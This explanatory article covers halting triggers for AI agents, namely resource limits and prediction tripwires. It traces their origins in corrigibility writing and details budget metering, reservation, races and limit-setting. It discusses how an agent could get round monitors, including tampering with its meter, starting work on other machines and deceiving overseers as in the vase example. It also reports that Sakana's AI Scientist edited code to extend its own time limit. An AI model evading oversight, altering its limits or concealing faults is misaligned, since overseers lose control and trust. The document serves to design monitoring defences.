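# Halting an AI agent when it overuses resources or its actions have unpredicted effects

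## What a halting trigger is and where the idea came from

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, in software or in the physical world, to complete a task. Most agents of 2025 and 2026 are language models that use tools to run commands, edit files, send messages and spend money, often for hours with nobody watching each step. A halting trigger is a condition, set in advance, under which a separate process stops the agent.

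A resource trigger stops an AI agent when it uses more computation, money or time than its task should need. A prediction trigger stops the agent when the result of an action contradicts a confident prediction. An advantage of both is that they need no list of forbidden acts. Engineers have long used similar mechanisms, such as the watchdog timer, which restarts a frozen computer, and the fault detector, which compares a machine with a model of it. Their use on AI agents is more recent, and several early proposals came from people worried about systems far more powerful than any that existed.

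### Twelve log files

In a hypothetical case, a server is short of disk space, and an operator tells an agent to delete the old log files in one directory. There are about 12 of them, but the agent deletes 1,240 files.

Each deletion is an *effect*, a change in the world or in a computer system that results from an action. A *monitor* is a process separate from the agent that measures what the agent uses or does. Here it might count tool calls (requests to run a command) and compare the disk before and after each one. The *trigger* is the condition under which the monitor stops the agent, such as "more than 30 tool calls", and its *threshold* is the measured level at which it fires, in this case 30. To *halt* the agent is to prevent it from taking further actions until someone, or a set rule, lets it resume, but this does not restore the deleted files.

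Suppose the agent deletes one file per call and happens to delete the right 12 first. The fault starts with the 13th deletion. The monitor allows the 30th call and blocks the 31st. By then the agent has deleted 18 files that it should have left alone, and 1,210 others survive. Those 18 actions are the *detection delay*, the time or number of actions between the start of a fault and the halt.

Now suppose that the agent does the whole job with one command, but the command deletes every log file on the disk. It uses a single tool call, a second or two of computer time and almost no money, so the resource trigger does not fire. This is a *miss*, a failure to halt when something was wrong. A prediction trigger would halt the agent. Before running the command, the agent recorded a 99% probability that between 10 and 15 files would disappear, and the monitor then counts 1,240 missing files. Because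 the files are already deleted, the halt can only prevent what the agent would have done next, such as emptying the backup folder to free more space.

The operator's "about 12" may have been a guess from memory, when the directory held 45 old logs. An agent that deletes exactly those 45, one at a time, sets off both triggers. This is a *false alarm*, a halt when nothing was wrong. The triggers can also miss a real problem. If the agent deletes 12 files and uses the expected amount of resources, but the files are the month's payment records, neither trigger fires unless the prediction also covered which files would be deleted.

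A *tripwire* is a trigger meant to reveal unexpected behaviour, including kinds nobody listed in advance. Writers on AI policy also use the word for a capability level that obliges a developer to act, but that is not the sense used here.

### Why the triggers need no description of the harm

The usual way to keep a program from doing damage is to forbid specific harmful actions in advance. A rule can bar an agent from touching files outside one directory or from running certain commands. Such rules are useful, but they cover only what their authors thought of.

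An agent could delete 1,240 files for many reasons. It may have written too broad a file pattern, misread the instruction, or obeyed text that an attacker planted in one of the logs. The server's clock may be wrong, so that every file looks old. The directory may contain a link to another directory, and the command may follow it. A rule-writer would have to foresee each of these causes separately. Comparing 1,240 with the predicted 12 catches all of them, including any that nobody foresaw, because it tests only whether the task is going as expected.

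The designer instead has to supply an expectation of what resources a task of this kind should use, or what this action should change. For a routine job, this is usually easier to write, since the operator already knows roughly what success looks like. But the trigger can catch a fault only if it shows up in something the monitor measures, which didn't happen with the 12 payment records. The expectation must also be sound, unlike the one used for the 45 old logs. When a trigger fires, the operator learns that events differed from the expectation, and then has to investigate which of the two was at fault.

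### Bostrom's tripwires and Yudkowsky's bounded tasks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed tripwires in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on machines that would greatly exceed human intelligence. He classed them as a form of capability control, which limits what a system can do without changing its aims. His tripwires run diagnostic tests on a system, possibly without its knowledge, and shut it down if they find signs of dangerous activity. Bostrom saw them mainly as a temporary safeguard during development. He doubted that they would hold a full superintelligence, which might get around any safeguard people devised.

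Bostrom's definition still requires someone to decide what counts as a sign of danger. The idea that a task has a proper size, and that exceeding it is itself suspicious, is closer to the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and unusually pessimistic writer on AI risk. In 2015 and 2016 he described a "task-based AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's) that would carry out human orders of limited scope, each achievable with a bounded amount of effort and resources. A commenter recalls this description under his post *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022). Yudkowsky contrasted such orders with goals that can always be achieved a little better with more effort.

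A resource trigger depends on that contrast. An operator can estimate what it should take to "delete the old logs" because the task has an end. "Keep this server as safe as possible" has no end, since another hour of work might always help a little. Any limit on the resources used for it is therefore arbitrary, and the operator can't infer from a breach whether the agent has gone wrong.

### The 2022 thread

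Corrigibility is an AI's acceptance of correction, including shutdown, by the people responsible for it. The wiki article *Corrigibility* describes a corrigible agent as one that reasons as if it were incomplete and possibly flawed in dangerous ways, and that has no incentive to deceive anyone. An agent that wants to deceive but can't does not meet this standard. Halting triggers are a less ambitious safeguard, since they work from outside the agent and require no assumptions about what it wants.

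Both triggers still appeared in the discussion of corrigibility. In June 2022 Yudkowsky was writing a list of principles for a limited AI, one that could carry out a single task without destroying the world, as an instalment (a "tag") of an online novel. Before publishing it, he invited readers of LessWrong, a forum where much early writing on AI risk appeared, to try to write a better list. They replied with brainstorms, many written in an hour or two, and nobody tested the ideas. The thread is therefore no evidence that the triggers work, but it contains recognisable versions of both.

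The clearest example of a resource trigger is in a long comment about hardware, which proposes running AGI only on special machines surrounded by simple monitors that are not AGI. The monitors would cut the power if the system unexpectedly drew significantly more of it, if its power use began to fluctuate oddly, if it kept requesting information after repeated refusals, or if a monitoring device failed to send its scheduled report. Basic microprocessors would do this without waiting for a human decision, and after an unexpected reset a person would have to restore the power by hand. The power rule is a tripwire in the full sense because it doesn't specify what the AI might be doing with the extra electricity. It also gives no figure for "significantly more", so nobody can estimate how often it would cut the power needlessly.

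Another commenter proposed that an AI should reach its decision and shut down within a fixed computation limit, but immediately recognized that a program the AI had recommended could still keep computing elsewhere after the shutdown.

A third line of thought came from ordinary engineering. One commenter observed that projects have expected margins for budget, time and materials, and that a contractor who can't find a solution within them talks to the client before trying something exotic. The reply was that the analogy holds only if the contractor does nothing dangerous while planning. An AI must do much of its planning without human involvement, and more computing power and access to information would help it plan, so it could have reason to break out of its confines before submitting anything for approval. If so, a monitor that measures resource use only while the AI carries out an approved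 plan would start too late to catch this.

The prediction trigger appears in several earlier forms in the thread. The shortest is a pair of instructions in one commenter's list: watch all the metrics, and predict every metric you watch, asking humans about any anomalies. The same commenter wanted the part of the system that makes predictions to be separate from the part that makes plans, rewarded for accuracy, and protected from the planner's influence. The commenter then had trouble sorting metrics into goals and side effects, because one can invent endless irrelevant metrics and it is unclear what makes a metric relevant. Anyone who builds a prediction trigger faces the same problem, since deleting a file changes the file count but also the disk's temperature and the time of the last write.

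Another commenter wanted plans split into pieces, each with its expected effects and a real-world test. Weaker AI systems of different design would also predict the plan's effects, and training would reward the main system for agreeing with them. The commenter hoped that a system trying to avoid doing what was asked would at least have to deceive intentionally, which other tools might then detect.

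Another proposal is that an AI should explain its intentions before acting, at several levels of detail. If unexpected events then change the plan so much that it is no longer a central example of what the AI explained, the AI should switch to a fallback specified beforehand. In the log-file case, the explanation would be "remove about a dozen old logs", and the fallback might be to stop and leave everything else in place.

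Lauro Langosco and Jan Kulveit, two of the named contributors to the thread, also wrote about stopping. Langosco wanted the AI to pause and notify its operators when its instructions are unclear, when it recognises a flaw in its own design, or when continuing would leave the operators deceived or less able to shut it down. These conditions have to be listed, and the AI itself has to notice them, so they lack the two properties that make an outside tripwire attractive. Kulveit's list, which *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* later expanded, includes "external watchdogs", small fast systems outside the AI that react when its behaviour departs from the familiar range. It also includes "tripwire artifacts", parts of the environment that are unrelated to the task and unknown to the AI. Disturbing them brings a large penalty rather than a halt, but a monitor could watch the same objects.

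One commenter wanted systems to raise an error and shut down at any sign of a problem, and to report as much as possible about the cause. Such a system fails often, so its designers will keep revising it. The most practical warning was that if they simply revise it until the errors stop, they may end up with a system that fails without raising an error.

### Yudkowsky's own list

Yudkowsky published his list soon afterwards in the novel *mad investor chaos and the woman of asmodeus*. It appears there as the notes of a fictional civilisation planning for an emergency in which it must quickly build a limited AI. He meant the engineering seriously, despite the whimsical setting.

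Yudkowsky opens the technical part with tasks bounded in space, time, knowledge and effort. His example is an animated broom ordered to fill a cauldron. The broom floods the workshop unless someone specifies how long the cauldron must stay full and that 99.9% certainty is as good as 99.99%. He applies the bound to every subtask as well. The system should use only "for" loops, which repeat a set number of times, and no "while" loops, which repeat until some condition holds and so may never end. When it looks for a strategy, it should stop when it finds one or after five minutes, whichever comes first.

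The list also contains an exception for odd probabilities. (In programming, an exception is a signal that interrupts a program's normal operation.) Yudkowsky suggests a floor of about 0.0001%, or one in a million. If a possibility less likely than that still seems important enough, by its expected value, to shape the plan, the system should raise an exception. For example, an agent that justified 1,228 extra deletions by a one-in-ten-million chance that a full disk would ruin something priceless would have to stop at that point. A prediction trigger is similar, but it interrupts an agent after it acts, because of something that has happened, rather than during planning because of something that might.

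Elsewhere he separates the part of the system that searches for solutions from the parts that check their safety with yes-or-no questions. The checking parts may only raise flags, and the search must not use their answers to shape its output. This proposal resembles the argument for a monitor outside the agent. He also wants an off-switch in every machine and plan that the system produces, so that switching off one does not leave others running.

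### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought the exercise was at the wrong level of abstraction for building such a system or thinking about one. He wanted to know what features of a system's training or operation make it corrigible, and did not see how anyone would use a long list of aspects such as "shuts down when asked".

Christiano's example is a cleaner who breaks a valuable vase. The cleaner can tell the owner, sweep up and keep quiet, make a feeble attempt to hide the evidence, or buy an identical vase and lie elaborately. The owner's opinion of these options falls from the first to the third, then jumps at the fourth because the owner notices nothing wrong. Christiano concluded that well-rated behaviour comes in two separate clusters, one honest and one thoroughly deceptive, with badly rated behaviour between them. He wanted people to study the difference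 between the clusters.

A commenter replied by describing the two clusters as basins, like valleys in a landscape. On this reading, a principle is worth listing if a designer can build it and it makes the good basin harder to leave, makes the bad one harder to reach or less deadly, or closes easy passages between them. "A corrigible AI does not try to hypnotise you" is probably true, but it fails this test because nobody can build it directly. The commenter thought the worst case was so hard because of the passages.

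The reply seems right about halting triggers, since an engineer can install a power meter or a file count without a theory of what makes an agent honest. Triggers could also detect the replacement of the vase. A resource monitor would register the money and the hour spent on the errand, and the errand would have effects that no prediction about cleaning would have included. The commenter made a similar point about limits on side effects, that an elaborate cover-up may require complicated changes to the surroundings, but added that this protection was not robust. I agree, because denying that there ever was a vase takes almost no resources.

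Later writers have continued to debate corrigibility more broadly. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* criticizes the basin metaphor. *Simplifying Corrigibility* defines corrigibility only as not resisting shutdown, and holds that almost everything else the commenters asked for in 2022 is compatible with how a goal-directed system would naturally behave. Theorists have since proved theorems about the property of not resisting shutdown.

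## Metering an agent's resources and enforcing a limit

A resource trigger needs a meter and a way to refuse the agent further resources once it reaches its limit. This is difficult mainly because agents spend much of their money on calls to a language model, and the exact cost of a call is unknown until it ends.

### What a monitor can count

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers usually charge by the token. A monitor can also measure an agent's use of other resources. These measurements differ in when they become available and in what an unusually high value suggests.

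| Resource | When the figure is available | What an excess can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Input before the call, output when the call ends | Repeated attempts, long reasoning, a conversation history that grows at every step |
| Money | An estimate after each call, the final bill later | The same faults, plus paid tools and rented machines |
| Elapsed time | Continuously | A frozen command or an endless loop |
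| Tool calls | Before each call runs | Retries, or a task that has grown beyond its instructions |
| Processes | When the operating system creates one | Background work, or extra copies of the agent |
| Processor and GPU time | Continuously, on machines the operator controls | Heavy computation that the task doesn't need |
| Network traffic | As data passes | Large downloads, leaked files, work sent to other machines |

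Tool calls are the easiest resource to control, because a monitor between the agent and its tools can refuse a request before it is carried out. But a count of calls weights listing a directory the same as wiping a disk. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured a coding agent on 144 runs of software engineering tasks, using two models, and found that the peak memory of a shell command varied 13.7-fold depending on what the command did.

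Their figures also show how a reading can mislead. The agent used on average only 13.2% of one processor core with one model and 7.6% with the other, but the first model ran in its provider's cloud, so the local reading left out the model's own computation. Bursts of memory use lasted one or two seconds, so a monitor that took a reading once a minute would miss most of them. Repeated commands, which can look like a runaway loop, were a normal part of these agents' work. In 28 of 33 tasks with one model and 108 of 111 with the other, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row.

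A limit can apply to a total, such as $500 for the whole task, or to a rate, such as $5 a minute. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system in which two of the four agents got stuck asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. If the spending was steady, it ran at about $3 a minute, so the rate limit would not have stopped the agents, but the $500 total would have stopped them within three hours.

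The rate limit works better against a sudden fault. An agent that starts hundreds of copies of itself might spend $500 in ten minutes, and the rate limit would catch it within the first minute. However, many existing rate limits only delay requests. The agent waits and tries again, so it keeps running unless the monitor is set to halt it when it exceeds the limit.

### The enforcement cycle

A language model writes its answer one token at a time until it produces a marker that ends the answer, so the answer's length is unknown at the start. Ye and Tan point out that even when a provider sends the answer piece by piece, the full usage figure arrives only at the end, although some providers now send running counts. A monitor that only adds up reported costs can't stop the call that exceeds the limit, only block the next one.

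The monitor can still work out the most a call could cost. It can count or estimate the input tokens beforehand, and providers let the caller set a maximum output length. If the input has *n* tokens at price *p* each, and the output can have at most *L* tokens at price *q* each, the call costs no more than *C* = *pn* + *qL*. At $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a call with 100,000 input tokens and an output cap of 35,000 costs at most $0.25 + $0.35, or $0.60. The cap may cut an answer short and waste the money spent on it, but it keeps a single call from overshooting the budget by more than *C*.

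The monitor enforces the limit by reserving the most that each call could cost before the agent makes it, then recording the actual cost afterward. For example, an agent with a $10 budget has already spent $7.00. The monitor estimates that the next call will cost at most $0.60 and reserves that sum, which leaves $2.40 available. After the agent makes the call, the provider reports a cost of $0.22, so the monitor records $7.22 as spent and releases the unused $0.38. If the $2.78 now available covers the most that the next call could cost, the cycle repeats. Otherwise, the monitor halts the agent.

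Let *B* be the budget, *S* the amount used so far, *R* the amount reserved for calls still running and *C* the amount to reserve for a new call. The monitor allows the new call only if *S* + *R* + *C* ≤ *B*. As long as no call uses more than its reservation, *S* can never exceed *B*.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists several ways that condition can fail. The provider may count tokens differently from the estimate, add its own text to the input, change its prices, or report usage incompletely. Khan also warns that some models produce hidden reasoning tokens, which providers bill but the output cap may not cover. An operator has to check how the chosen provider defines its cap, because a cap that leaves out billable tokens does not limit the total cost.

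A crash after a call is sent but before its cost is recorded creates another gap, because the call may have gone through. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that records each outside action and reserves the resources it needs before sending the request. If the system crashes and can't establish what happened, it marks the outcome as unknown rather than assuming the action failed or blindly repeating it. A budget monitor can follow the same rule and keep the $0.60 reserved until someone has checked the provider's records.

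### Eight workers sharing $10

Reservation matters most when several agents spend from one budget at once. Suppose eight workers share $10, each call costs at most $0.60, and each worker checks just before a call that the recorded total is below $10. If the total is $9.99, all eight may check at the same moment, find that they are within the limit, and make their calls. The final bill can then reach $14.79, because this check allows an overshoot of up to $4.80, eight times the largest cost of one call.

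Including the estimate in the check helps only a little. At a recorded total of $9.40, one more $0.60 call just fits within the limit, so each of the eight can pass the check and together they can still bring the total to $14.20.

If each worker must reserve its $0.60 before spending it, then when the total stands at $9.40, one worker reserves the last of the money and the monitor refuses the other seven. The check and the reservation have to be a single operation that no other worker can interrupt, which programmers usually arrange with a lock. Otherwise, several workers can still pass the check before any of them has reserved the money.

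Reservation also leaves money idle. With $7.00 spent, only five of the eight workers can run at once, even if their calls turn out to cost $0.20 each. A refused worker may succeed a moment later, when the others release the money they didn't use. The monitor should therefore make it wait, and halt the whole task only when no calls are running and the remaining money can't cover another call.

Khan reproduced the race with three workers, a budget of $0.0006 and calls that cost $0.00023 each. Without a lock, all three workers went ahead in all 30 trials, spending $0.00069 per trial. With a lock and reservations, spending always stayed within the budget, but only one worker ran per trial. The budget could have covered two calls, but the program reserved $0.00031 for each, and two reservations exceeded the budget. Khan had set the model to give nearly identical answers each time, so the trials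 demonstrate the race but can't be used to estimate how often it occurs in practice.

### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

An operator can instead give each worker a fixed share of the budget. When Khan split $0.0006 equally among three workers, each share was less than the reservation for one call, so none of them could do anything. With a budget of $0.001, all three finished, at a total cost of $0.00069. Fixed shares prevent the race, but they can leave agents unable to work even when the group as a whole has enough money.

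Ye and Tan developed the most detailed scheme for dividing budgets. Their "agent contract" sets out an agent's inputs, required output, permitted skills, resource limits, time limit, success criteria and conditions for ending early. The contract ends when the agent meets the success criteria, reaches any resource limit, runs out of time or receives a cancellation. An agent that delegates work issues subcontracts, and their combined budgets must not exceed its own. Ye and Tan call this a conservation law.

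An agent that delegates a task can divide the budget among its sub-agents in proportion to the estimated difficulty of each part, or equally if nobody can estimate the difficulty. It can also let the sub-agents request what they need, up to a ceiling. The delegating agent typically keeps 10–15% for coordination and surprises. When a sub-agent finishes, its unused allowance returns to the pool for the others to use.

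In one experiment, three language-model agents (a researcher, an analyst and a report-writer) worked through 50 topics under such contracts. Ye and Tan report no violations of the conservation law, meaning that the shares allocated to the agents never added up to more than the total budget. This can be checked before the work begins. But one agent with a 40,000-token budget used 56,000 tokens before the monitor halted it, which can happen when a monitor counts usage after each action. Khan later tested the released software and found that it could refuse a call beforehand if the call might exceed the budget.

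A second experiment did not test whether halting an agent at a token limit works, because no run can have reached the limit. One agent wrote code and another reviewed it, on 70 programming problems. With contracts, average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and the success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference small enough to be chance. The contract allowed 50,000 tokens, and a single run that used them all would by itself have produced about three times the variance that Ye and Tan report. The reduction in tokens must have come from the other differences between the conditions. Agents under contract had at most three rounds of revision, against six for the rest, and received messages about their remaining budget. The experiment therefore supports limiting the number of rounds and telling agents how much of their budget remains.

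Even simple budget accounting can go wrong. *Concordat* (2026) describes an agent framework that deducts a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's, so that the two can't spend the same money. An early version accepted negative amounts, so giving a sub-agent an allowance of minus $5 would have added $5 to the parent's budget. That version also kept running after the dollar budget ran out. The developers have fixed both faults and also forbid an unlimited allowance for a sub-agent whose parent has a limit.

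### A catalogue of 63 overruns

Khan's main contribution is a catalogue of cases in which agents spent more than their users intended. Khan chose 21 open-source projects, each with at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, and searched their public bug reports for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". Khan kept 110 of the 167 candidates, and 63 of those were confirmed overruns. The rest were mostly requests for budget features and admissions by developers that such features were missing. The largest single loss was about $2,150. Another user lost $235 in four days to a fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

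The catalogue can't show how common overruns are, because Khan looked for them in projects that already had a budget setting or a complaint about cost. The count of 63 is also less certain than it looks, because Khan reached it using a grouping that the second reader didn't check. That reader independently labelled the entries as fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, developers' comments or feature requests, and agreed well with the first reader (Cohen's kappa was 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

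Khan sorted all 110 entries by cause. The most common cause, with 27 entries, is the retry loop, in which an agent keeps repeating something that fails. Another 22 are metering faults, in which cost figures were missing or wrong. Growing conversation histories and growing stores of data account for 13 each, the absence of any budget mechanism for 12, and races among sub-agents for 11. In the remaining 12, the framework silently ignored a setting or handled images and similar material wastefully. The two readers agreed only moderately on causes (kappa 0.44), so the exact counts deserve little weight.

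In one of Khan's cases, a component meant to observe the agent's run sent up to two million tokens to a model in a single call. A list of forbidden actions would probably not have included this, but a spending limit would have covered both it and the retry loops. Khan presents the cases as software faults and does not claim that any agent was pursuing its own aims. They are therefore evidence that limits catch bugs, which is a more modest claim than the one made for tripwires.

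Khan also notes that the catalogue contains no case in which someone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. A search of complaints was unlikely to find one, because people rarely file bug reports about overruns that cost them nothing.

As a remedy, Khan wrote a small library in the programming language Rust. It treats a budget as an object that a program can use only once. After spending from the budget or splitting it, the program receives a new object for the remainder and can no longer use the old one. The compiler therefore rejects a program that contains the race described above. It rejected all nine test programs that misused a budget, and in 160 live runs of the library with varied model outputs, resource use never exceeded the limit.

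Khan acknowledges that a four-line Python counter limited a single agent's spending as well as the library did when both used the same cost estimates. With several agents, a counter with a correct lock also did as well. The library's advantage is that a programmer can't forget the lock. But its default estimates reserved on average 6.2 times the true cost, and it tracks only one running program, so it can't cover agents spread over several. Khan has not proved that the compiled program preserves the guarantee. None of the 21 projects uses Rust, so the library would not have been available to the people whose losses the catalogue records.

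### Hard and soft limits

All the mechanisms so far are *hard limits*, which something outside the agent enforces. A *soft limit* is one that the operator only states to the agent, for instance by writing "you have 20,000 tokens left" into its instructions. (Engineers use the word differently. Linux has a "soft" memory limit that slows a program down and a "hard" one that can kill it, but the operating system enforces both.)

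Soft limits are useful because the agent can plan around them, by choosing a cheaper method or delivering a partial answer before the money runs out, whereas a hard limit may stop it in the middle of a step. But an agent can ignore a soft limit or misjudge its progress. Ye and Tan cite earlier work in which language models often exceeded a stated token budget when it was tight.

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, tried to train agents to stay within a budget. They used two small versions of the open model Qwen3.5, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on simulated tasks such as operating a set of phone-style apps by writing code. They showed the agent its total and remaining budget at every turn, but this information alone had little effect. Given 36 steps, the larger untrained model finished the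 task within budget 37% of the time, and the smaller one 19%. With token budgets, the larger untrained model stayed within its limit less than half the time.

Lamb and colleagues then compared several ways of rewarding the agents. Cutting off each training run at the limit worked rather poorly, because the agent never experienced an overrun and so had little chance to learn to avoid one. Agents solved more tasks within budget when they were allowed to overrun but received no reward if they did. Penalizing every overrun generally made agents stay within the limit most reliably, but they solved fewer tasks within budget, perhaps because they became hesitant near the limit. The best methods clearly improved on the untrained models, including at budgets not used in training and on an unfamiliar set of tasks.

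No method made the models obey their budgets perfectly, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still needs an external cutoff. Their evidence comes from small models in simulations, each trained to manage one resource at a time. Still, it suggests using a soft limit to help the agent finish in time and a hard limit to stop it when it doesn't.

Through training, agents with a tight limit on steps learned to do more in each step. They made about 1.9 requests to the apps per step when they had 10 steps, and 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32. This is good budgeting, and the instructions encouraged it. But a monitor that counts only steps would miss some of the activity, so an operator who limits one resource should keep measuring the others.

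### Limits in current agent products

Most agent frameworks have some built-in limits, but usually not on spending. Ye and Tan used vendors' documentation to compare eight frameworks: LangGraph, AutoGen, CrewAI, OpenAI's Agents SDK, Google's ADK, Amazon Bedrock, LlamaIndex and smolagents. All eight can limit the number of rounds and the elapsed time. Seven have built-in token limits, and LangGraph partly supports them. Ye and Tan found no cost budgets in any of the eight, but Khan credits Bedrock with a spending cutoff for each session, so Ye and Tan's verdict may be too harsh or out of date.

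Some newer frameworks treat limits as part of an agent's definition. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a design from the company behind Snapchat, includes a sample file that allows a code-reviewing agent 50,000 tokens and ten steps. *Concordat* counts tokens, tool calls and dollars, and caps each answer at the number of tokens remaining. It has no price list, so its dollar limit never takes effect unless the developer supplies the dollar amounts.

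Limiting an agent's rounds is a poor substitute for limiting its spending. Khan ran a retry loop with a $0.02 budget in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, using their limits on rounds or steps, and each exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. Two tools that track dollars, a monitoring add-on and a gateway for model calls, also exceeded it every time because they checked the total only after a call returned.

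Model providers also offer account-wide spending limits. Khan considers these stronger than any limit in the agent's own software, since the agent's code can't bypass them. But they can't give separate allowances to the agents in one session or add up spending across several providers, so they work best as a backup to finer limits.

### Keeping the meter out of the agent's reach

A hard limit works only if the agent can't change it. In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI reported that when an experiment ran too long, its AI Scientist, a system for automating research, had tried to extend the time limit by editing the code.

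An agent can tamper with its monitor by accident. In the log-file case, the monitor might store its count of tool calls in a file on the same server. An agent that deletes every log would delete the count too, and the monitor might start again from zero. The count, the threshold and the program that compares them should therefore belong to an account whose files the agent can't change, preferably on another machine.

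Zhang's design assumes that an attacker may control everything the model writes, as well as the files and web pages it reads. The surrounding system holds the budget and checks both it and the agent's permissions at the point where an action would take effect. Having money left does not authorise an action that the agent lacks permission to take. Zhang concedes that an administrator with direct access to the database could alter the local records. An operator who gives an agent administrator rights for convenience may therefore also give it control over its own metering.

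The meter must also count work that the agent starts but does not do itself. On a single Linux machine, the operating system can do most of this. It can put an agent and all the processes it starts in one group, add up what they use, and freeze or kill them together. Zheng and colleagues note that the command that kills the group also kills processes that are still being created, which matters if a program is copying itself as fast as the monitor can stop the copies.

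Such a group does not extend to other computers. An agent might rent a cloud machine, submit a job to a company's computing cluster, or ask for help from another agent that has its own budget. Suppose the agent in the log-file case sets up a nightly clean-up on a separate server. This takes one tool call and almost no tokens, but the clean-up may go on deleting files for years after the agent has finished. A commenter in the 2022 thread foresaw this problem.

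Operators can narrow this gap by controlling how an agent starts work elsewhere. If every model call passes through a gateway that holds the only access key, sub-agents can't use unrecorded tokens on the operator's account. If the agent can rent machines only through a service that deducts the full rental from its budget in advance and switches each machine off when its rental ends, the budget covers the machine even after the agent has stopped. Operators can also set expiry dates on scheduled jobs.

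An agent's resource use is harder to measure when someone else pays for it. An agent that uses a free online service or another person's access key adds nothing to the operator's bill. The only trace may be a little network traffic, which is one reason to meter traffic and restrict which addresses the agent can reach.

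## Choosing the level of a resource limit

A monitor that reserves money before each call can hold an agent to almost any budget, but the operator still has to choose the amount. The right amount depends on whether the limit is meant to cap spending or to detect when a run has gone wrong.

### Capping expense and detecting faults

If a company runs an agent 1,000 times a day and caps each run at $50, the agent can't spend more than $50,000 a day. To choose the cap, the company needs to know how much it can afford to lose and what a finished task is worth, but not what a normal run costs.

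A limit meant to detect faults has to be just above the range of normal runs. If the typical run costs $2, one that has already cost $30 has probably gone wrong, even if the company could easily afford to let it finish. The company can also set a higher limit based on what it can afford. The monitor halts the agent at the lower limit until someone has looked at the run, and ends the run at the higher one. The lower limit is harder to choose because it depends on how much normal runs vary.

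### Setting a level from past runs

Most agent runs are fairly cheap and a few are very expensive. A common model for such costs is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the costs follow a bell curve. The operator takes the natural logarithm of each past run's cost and works out the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the results. The limit is then

*T* = exp(*μ* + *zσ*),

where *z* fixes the share of normal runs that will exceed the limit: 2.33 for 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%.

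If the median cost is $2 and *σ* is 0.8, 99% of normal runs cost less than about $12.90 (the 99th percentile), and 99.9% cost less than about $23.70 (the 99.9th). At 1,000 normal runs a day, a limit of $12.90 gives about 10 false alarms a day, and a limit of $23.70 gives about one. These figures are sensitive to *σ*, which the operator can only estimate. If its true value is 1.0, about seven normal runs a day will exceed $23.70.

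Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the documentation for a feature that shows Claude models a running countdown of tokens, recommends a similar method. The developer runs a representative sample of tasks without a budget, records the tokens used by each, and sets the initial budget at the 99th percentile. The budget is only a soft limit, but if it is too low, such as 20,000 tokens for a coding job that takes hours, the model may refuse the job, drastically reduce its scope or stop early with a partial result.

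The developer also has to measure past runs the same way the monitor will measure new ones. An agent typically resends the whole conversation with every request, but Anthropic's countdown includes each token only once, so a limit based on one count would be badly wrong for the other. In a three-turn example, the countdown falls by 19,000 tokens, while the requests contain about 20,800 tokens of input and the model generates another 15,000.

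Past runs can also be a poor guide if an earlier limit cut some of them short. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran a coding agent thousands of times, at first with a limit of 60 turns, which stopped 112 runs. When Smékal repeated those runs with a limit of 120 turns, 108 succeeded, so nearly all the original halts were probably false alarms. Most of the halted runs were on tasks with sparse instructions, which take more turns. A new limit based only on the runs that finished would have been too low for those tasks.

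### A limit that assumes no distribution

An operator who distrusts the lognormal curve can set the limit at the highest resource use of any past run. Suppose that the resource use of *n* past runs and the next run is equally likely to fall in any order. Each run then has the same chance of being the highest, so the next run exceeds the limit with probability 1/(*n* + 1), or less if runs can tie for the highest.

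With 99 past runs, the chance of a false alarm on the next run is at most 1%. To lower that to 0.1%, the operator needs 999 runs. The lognormal formula can produce a 0.1% limit from 50 runs, but only by assuming the curve holds well beyond the data.

The guarantee is an average over all the samples the operator might have collected. A particular set of 99 runs may include no expensive ones, so there is about a 13% chance that more than 2% of later runs will exceed its maximum. A single faulty run in the sample can also make the limit too high, since a runaway that cost $400 would set it at $400. Using the second-largest cost as the limit protects against one such run, and the next run exceeds that limit with probability at most 2/(*n* + 1).

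### Weighing a needless halt against a fault

A percentile determines how often the monitor halts normal runs, but the operator still has to decide how many false alarms are worth having. Let *C* be the cost of a needless halt, *L* the loss that a halt would avert if the run were faulty, and *p* the probability that it is faulty. Halting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and letting the run continue has an expected cost of *pL*. Halting is therefore cheaper when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

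*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

If a needless halt wastes $20 of someone's time and a justified halt prevents a $5,000 loss, the monitor should halt the agent once the probability of a fault exceeds 20/5,020, or about 0.4%.

To find *p*, the operator starts with how common faults are and adjusts for the run's cost. Suppose 0.1% of runs are faulty, and this run's cost is five times as likely in a faulty run as in a normal one. The odds of a fault then rise from 1:999 to 5:999, a probability of about 0.5%. About 199 of every 200 halts at this probability will be false alarms, which waste $3,980 in total, but the one correct halt saves $5,000, so the monitor should halt the run.

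On these figures, halting a run is worthwhile once its cost is about four times as likely for a faulty run as for a healthy one. Converting that ratio into a dollar limit requires an estimate of what faulty runs cost. Suppose their costs are also lognormal with a *σ* of 0.8, but with a median of $20, and that one of the day's 1,000 runs is faulty. The ratio then reaches four at about $9.30. The table compares that limit with the two percentiles and the $50 cap. The expected daily loss is $20 for each false alarm plus $5,000 for each faulty run the monitor misses.

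| Limit per run | False alarms a day | Faulty runs halted | Expected daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.30 | 27 | 83% | $1,390 |
| $12.90 | 10 | 71% | $1,660 |
| $23.70 | 1 | 42% | $2,940 |
| $50 | 0.03 | 13% | $4,370 |

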